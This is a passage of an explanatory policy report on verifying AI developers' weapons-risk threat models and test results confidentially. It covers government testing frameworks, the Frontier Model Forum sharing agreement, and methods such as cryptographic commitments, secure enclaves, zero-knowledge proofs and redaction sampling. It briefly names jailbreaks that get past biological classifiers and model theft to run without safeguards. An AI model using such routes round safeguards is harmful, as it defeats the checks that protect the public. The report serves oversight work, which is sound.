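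The White House has also been secretive about its newest arrangement, a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

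*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the US voluntary testing scheme as a test of hacking abilities, so it may not help outsiders check CBRN claims. Keeping test questions secret can be justified, but publishing the start date and the list of participating companies would not be hazardous. Without that information, the public can't tell whether a released model went through the process.

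### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers also share information with each other. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, summarises the agreement's three categories.

| Category | What it could include for CBRN risks |
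|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure | A jailbreak that gets past a biological classifier |
| Threats of unauthorised access to a model, or of tampering with it | An attempt to steal a model and run it without safeguards |
| Capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A test in which a model gave novices significant help |

The illustrative examples in the right-hand column suggest that the agreement suits specific findings better than whole threat models. A developer could tell its competitors that novices did well with its model, but the developer's reasons for expecting one kind of attacker rather than another don't fit neatly into any category. The Forum's reporting tiers do allow members to share full threat models with each other.

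Other developers are well qualified to criticise a threat model, because they run similar tests and employ similar experts. If one company expected an attacker to need months of help and another expected a single conversation to be enough, comparing their reasons could expose a mistake. The comparison could also lead both companies to adopt the more convenient assumption. Competitors might be willing to criticise each other, but they all want to avoid a public dispute over whether their models are safe.

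The agreement can therefore make models safer without helping anyone outside the industry check a claim. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members were implementing and using it. The Forum could report how many warnings members exchanged in each category and how many led to a fix. These counts would give readers some idea of whether the agreement works, and publishing them would not require describing any weakness.

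Anthropic also offered to share its approach to the nuclear classifier through the Forum, so that other companies could build their own with the NNSA. This may be the most valuable kind of sharing for nuclear risk, because someone Claude refuses can try another chatbot within minutes.

### When the government is also a customer or an opponent

The NNSA wants to stop other countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons, so it has a strong reason to help block dangerous answers. But it is also responsible for the American nuclear arsenal and has wanted to use Claude itself. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the agency had spent more than a year working with Anthropic on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. An agency that hopes to use a model might be reluctant to call it dangerous, or might test it more carefully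 because its own secrets are at stake.

The relationship also depends on politics. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people.

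In August, a judge in Northern California found that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the company had lost its challenge.

The dispute was not about whether Claude could help someone build a bomb. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the government, but it can't update the indicators properly or check new models against classified knowledge. A written agreement that kept safety testing separate from purchasing would make this work less vulnerable to future disputes. It would also give developers less reason to worry that refusing a contract could lead to an unfair assessment.

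Governments have a different conflict of interest over biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons includes secret weapons programmes, some of which are run by states. If Anthropic sent the full threat model to many governments, one of them might be the kind of actor it describes. That is a reason to share the full model with only a few governments and to give most governments only the conclusions and the evidence that someone competent has checked them.

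### Developers outside the circle

Most of this sharing is voluntary, and developers' promises to tell governments about dangerous models vary widely. The Future of Life Institute compared these promises using documents up to late 2025. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google said it would "aim" to share information if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Google itself would decide whether its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, so officials might never hear about a dangerous ability that the company wrongly believed was under control. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

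It also found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. xAI published more of its threat model than most developers, so a developer that is open with the public doesn't necessarily cooperate in private.

Under rules from 2023, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai must report unlawful content and misuse to the Chinese authorities. These rules mainly concern online speech, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they aren't directly tied to catastrophic risks. Z.ai told the institute that it had also set up a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular dangers, such as biological ones.

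A warning that reaches the Chinese authorities may not reach Washington or London, and vice versa. The NNSA is unlikely to give its list of nuclear indicators to a Chinese company, since even an unclassified list shows what American experts look for. Warnings about jailbreaks would be easier to share, because Chinese and American developers could use them to fix their own systems without exchanging knowledge of weapons.

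## Technical ways to check a claim without revealing it

A developer that shares a threat model in confidence has to trust the reader not to leak it, and the reader has to trust that the developer handed over the real document and tested the real AI model. Four methods reduce the trust each side needs.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
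| Commitment | A threat model, a threshold and a random value | A short code that anyone can store | The document hasn't changed since the developer published the code | Whether the document was any good |
| Secure enclave | One party's model and another's questions | A score, or the model's answers | Agreed software ran the test, and neither side saw the other's secrets | Whether the questions measure the danger |
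| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret model, questions and answers | A file that anyone can check | A particular model gave those answers | Whether testers got the best out of the model |
| Random sample | A set of redacted passages | A reviewer's verdict on some of them | How common unjustified redactions could be | Anything missing from the set |

### Committing to a threshold in advance

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic settled on its revised CB-2 threshold before it saw the results for Claude Mythos 5. A reviewer could have checked this if Anthropic had published a cryptographic commitment to the threshold before testing.

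Commitments rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different code. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a way to run safety tests on secure hardware, lists two standard requirements for these functions. Pre-image resistance means nobody can recover the file from its code. Collision resistance means nobody can find two files with the same code, so a developer can't prepare two threat models and choose between them later.

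Suppose a developer sets an uplift threshold of 2.8 and wants to keep it secret until a trial is over. If it publishes the hash of "The threshold is 2.8", an outsider can find the threshold by hashing the same sentence with each of the 31 values from 1.0 to 4.0, in steps of 0.1, until one matches. The developer therefore adds a long random value to the sentence before hashing it. With a 256-bit random value, the number of possibilities has 78 digits, which is far too many to try.

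The full procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes down its threat model and threshold, and adds a random value that it keeps secret.
2. It publishes the hash of the whole file, which fixes the date.
3. It runs the test.
4. It gives a reviewer the file, including the random value, in confidence. The reviewer hashes it and compares the result with the published code.

If the codes match, the reviewer can announce that the developer didn't change the document after step 2, without quoting a word of it.

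A developer can also hash each section separately, with its own random value, then hash the list of resulting codes and publish that final code. It could later show the threshold to everyone and the route to a weapon only to a cleared reviewer. The public and the reviewer could each check what they were shown against the same published code. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint about verifying the answers of commercial chatbots, uses a similar structure to commit to the record of a model's calculations.

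Commitments could also make California's five-year storage rule more useful. An official who obtained an unredacted passage in the fourth year would struggle to tell whether someone had edited it, but she could check in seconds if the public version had included a hash of the full one.

This method has two loopholes. A developer could publish ten commitments with different thresholds, then reveal only the one that suits the result. It could also run the test privately before committing to anything, because the hash doesn't show when the test was run. A public register with one numbered commitment per model would close the first loophole. To close the second, a reviewer would need to see the company's internal test logs. A developer with a good reason to revise its threat model partway through could publish a second commitment and show the reviewer both versions.

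### Testing a private model with private questions

An outside tester who sends secret questions through a chatbot's ordinary interface lets the developer see them, and they may end up in the next model's training data. If the developer instead gives her the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), someone could steal the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements are especially poor at protecting the tester's secrets.

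A secure enclave is a protected computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two organisations can use one to test a model. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Once both sides confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on, one sends in the model and the other sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

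The software needs careful checking, since a program inside the enclave could copy the questions and send them out. Two organisations can look for this if they show each other all their code. If a developer wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can confirm that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test, which used public substitutes for the secret material. GPT-2, an old open model, replaced Claude, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and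 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on the test and approving it.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind for a proprietary model of this class. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, and the testers could not see the weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, along with subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran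 a second test with its own questions.

In AVERI's test, the model's full answers left the enclave, rather than just a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. This is a sensible way to grade long answers, but it lets people outside the enclave read whatever the model wrote about weapons. An automated grader inside the enclave would avoid this, but both sides would have to trust it.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and say AVERI knew about the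 uninspected code when it accepted the arrangement. A repeat on another company's cloud, with an independent body checking the signatures, would be more convincing.

The protection slows computation by less than 5%, so speed is not the main obstacle. But Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many, and the 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about a model. NIST, the parent body of the US testing centre, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind.

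Enclaves would suit SecureBio's withheld questions, or any other fixed set that a developer shouldn't see. They are less useful for a human trial like Anthropic's, which depends on people working with the model for days. The tester also needs to know that the enclave holds the model she meant to test, with its safeguards on or off as agreed. A developer could help by publishing a hash of the weights it releases, which the enclave could compare with a hash of the weights it receives.

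### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use such proofs for test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They convert a model into a long list of equations. The developer runs the test as usual, then computes a proof that weights with a certain hash produce the recorded answer to each question. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights. A second proof can cover the marking, so that the developer reveals only the total score.

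A customer who doubts that she is using the tested model can also challenge the developer to prove that one of her answers came from weights with that model's hash. Random challenges would make it risky for the developer to substitute a different model.

The basic design uses public questions, which wouldn't be acceptable for a test about weapons. South and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private and publishing only a hash of them, but they point out that readers can't learn anything from a score alone if they don't know the questions. A biosecurity reviewer could read the questions in confidence, confirm that they match the hash and say publicly whether they test the right skills.

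These proofs used to be too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Two newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one of them and also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for zkLLM, an older system.

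| Proof system | Size of the model | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

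The figures come from different hardware and cover different amounts of checking. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer, according to Solberg, who works on the rival system. A Sable proof covers the whole answer. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast commercial setup takes to process the same text.

A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices for graphics processors. Proving every answer on a 600-question test, at 4,096 tokens per question, would cost about $38 and take one processor 15 hours. But each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or 33 such tests. He therefore recommends Sable in its current form only for models whose weights are already public.

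Both systems' proofs also apply to a copy of the model rather than the original. The copy is needed because a proof requires exact whole numbers, and commercial models round their calculations in ways that vary slightly from run to run. Sable's whole-number copy of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard text. Copies of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. A difference that small would matter only if a model were close to a threshold, but nobody has shown that the difference stays that small on long laboratory protocols.

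Song tries to avoid needing the copy by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass, although Song argues that the usual ways of cheating would affect more than that. The first version also doesn't cover separate classifiers, which would need their own commitments. A proof that the right model had answered Anthropic's contractors would therefore not have shown that the blocking classifiers were off.

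Nor can a proof show that human graders, like those in Anthropic's trial, marked the plans well.

Anchuri and colleagues offer a much faster check. The developer commits to a record of everything the model computed during a run, then opens a few randomly chosen entries. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The guarantee is weaker because it depends on an assumption about how the inner workings of different models differ, and the checker sees some of the weights. These drawbacks may be acceptable in a confidential audit.

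### Sampling redactions

Random checks work for documents as well as calculations. Suppose that a developer has made several hundred redactions and 10% of them are unjustified. If a reviewer reads 20 drawn at random, the chance that all 20 are justified is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. She therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one bad redaction. In general, if a share *p* of the redactions is unjustified and she reads *n* of them, the chance is:

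1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of redactions that are unjustified | Chance of finding at least one in 20 | Number to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Sampling greatly reduces the amount of dangerous material a reviewer sees, but it makes sense only when there is a lot to check. Anthropic's February chapter on known weapons had ten marked redactions, so a reviewer should read them all. Sampling would be more useful for checking the thousands of users whom Anthropic may exempt from its classifiers, since an auditor could learn a good deal from 59 randomly chosen vetting files.

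If a reviewer checks a random sample of 20 redactions and finds them all justified, she still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that up to 14% of the whole set is unjustified. The check also depends on her recognising an unjustified redaction when she reads one. If 10% of the set is unjustified, her chance of catching at least one is 88% if she recognises them all, and 64% if she misses half of them.

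The developer must not control the draw. If it could secretly repeat the draw, it would need only about eight attempts on average to get a sample in which every passage was harmless. It should therefore publish a cryptographic commitment to the full set of passages before anyone knows which ones the reviewer will read. The sample could then be selected using a random number from outside the company, such as a public lottery result.

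Sampling also gives every passage the same chance of being read, however important it is. If the developer's verdict depends on one redaction out of 200, a reviewer who reads 20 has only a 10% chance of seeing it. She should read every passage that matters to the conclusion and sample the rest. Sampling will never turn up material that the developer left out without marking it, however many passages she reads.

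### Lessons from arms control

Weapons inspectors have long had to confirm facts about places and objects they aren't allowed to examine fully. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that any member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask the treaty's enforcement body to launch a "challenge" inspection. Only specially designated inspectors may take part, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

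The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation through a procedure called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a sample of buildings that they choose. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation.

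State laws and Anthropic's policy call for AI developers to explain why they redacted a passage but, unlike the treaty, they don't call for other evidence for the claim it supported. A developer that followed the treaty's rule might let a reviewer question the staff who wrote the passage, or run a test that doesn't require reading it. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute.

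Nuclear inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object but displays only a yes or a no. The host country worries that the device might store the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the host might have rigged it to display a yes. Users of a secure enclave have the same two worries.

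Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method in 2014, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) developed it further. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses photographic film. The host exposes two films with a negative image of a warhead and seals them in boxes. Radiation then passes through a reference warhead onto one film and through the object under test onto the other. If an object matches the negative, its image cancels the negative out and the film turns an even grey, with no trace of the design.

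A cheating host could prepare one of the films to match a fake. But if the inspectors decide at random which box goes behind which object, the host has at most a 50% chance of guessing correctly. After ten independent rounds, the chance of cheating undetected is less than 1 in 1,000.

Arms control researchers have also had to deal with tools that one side doesn't trust. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads with cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. It combines hash functions so that neither country has to rely on the other's choice of function. AI testers could similarly ask for a second body to verify an enclave's signatures, rather than relying on the company whose model they are testing.

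The film method shows that two objects match, but inspectors have to establish separately that the reference object is a real warhead, perhaps by choosing one from a deployed missile. A biological threat model has no such reference object. Commitments, enclaves, proofs and samples can show that a developer followed its stated procedure, but the developer could still be wrong about where novices get stuck. South and colleagues concede that a verified test is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and judging the evaluation still requires an expert who has read the threat model.
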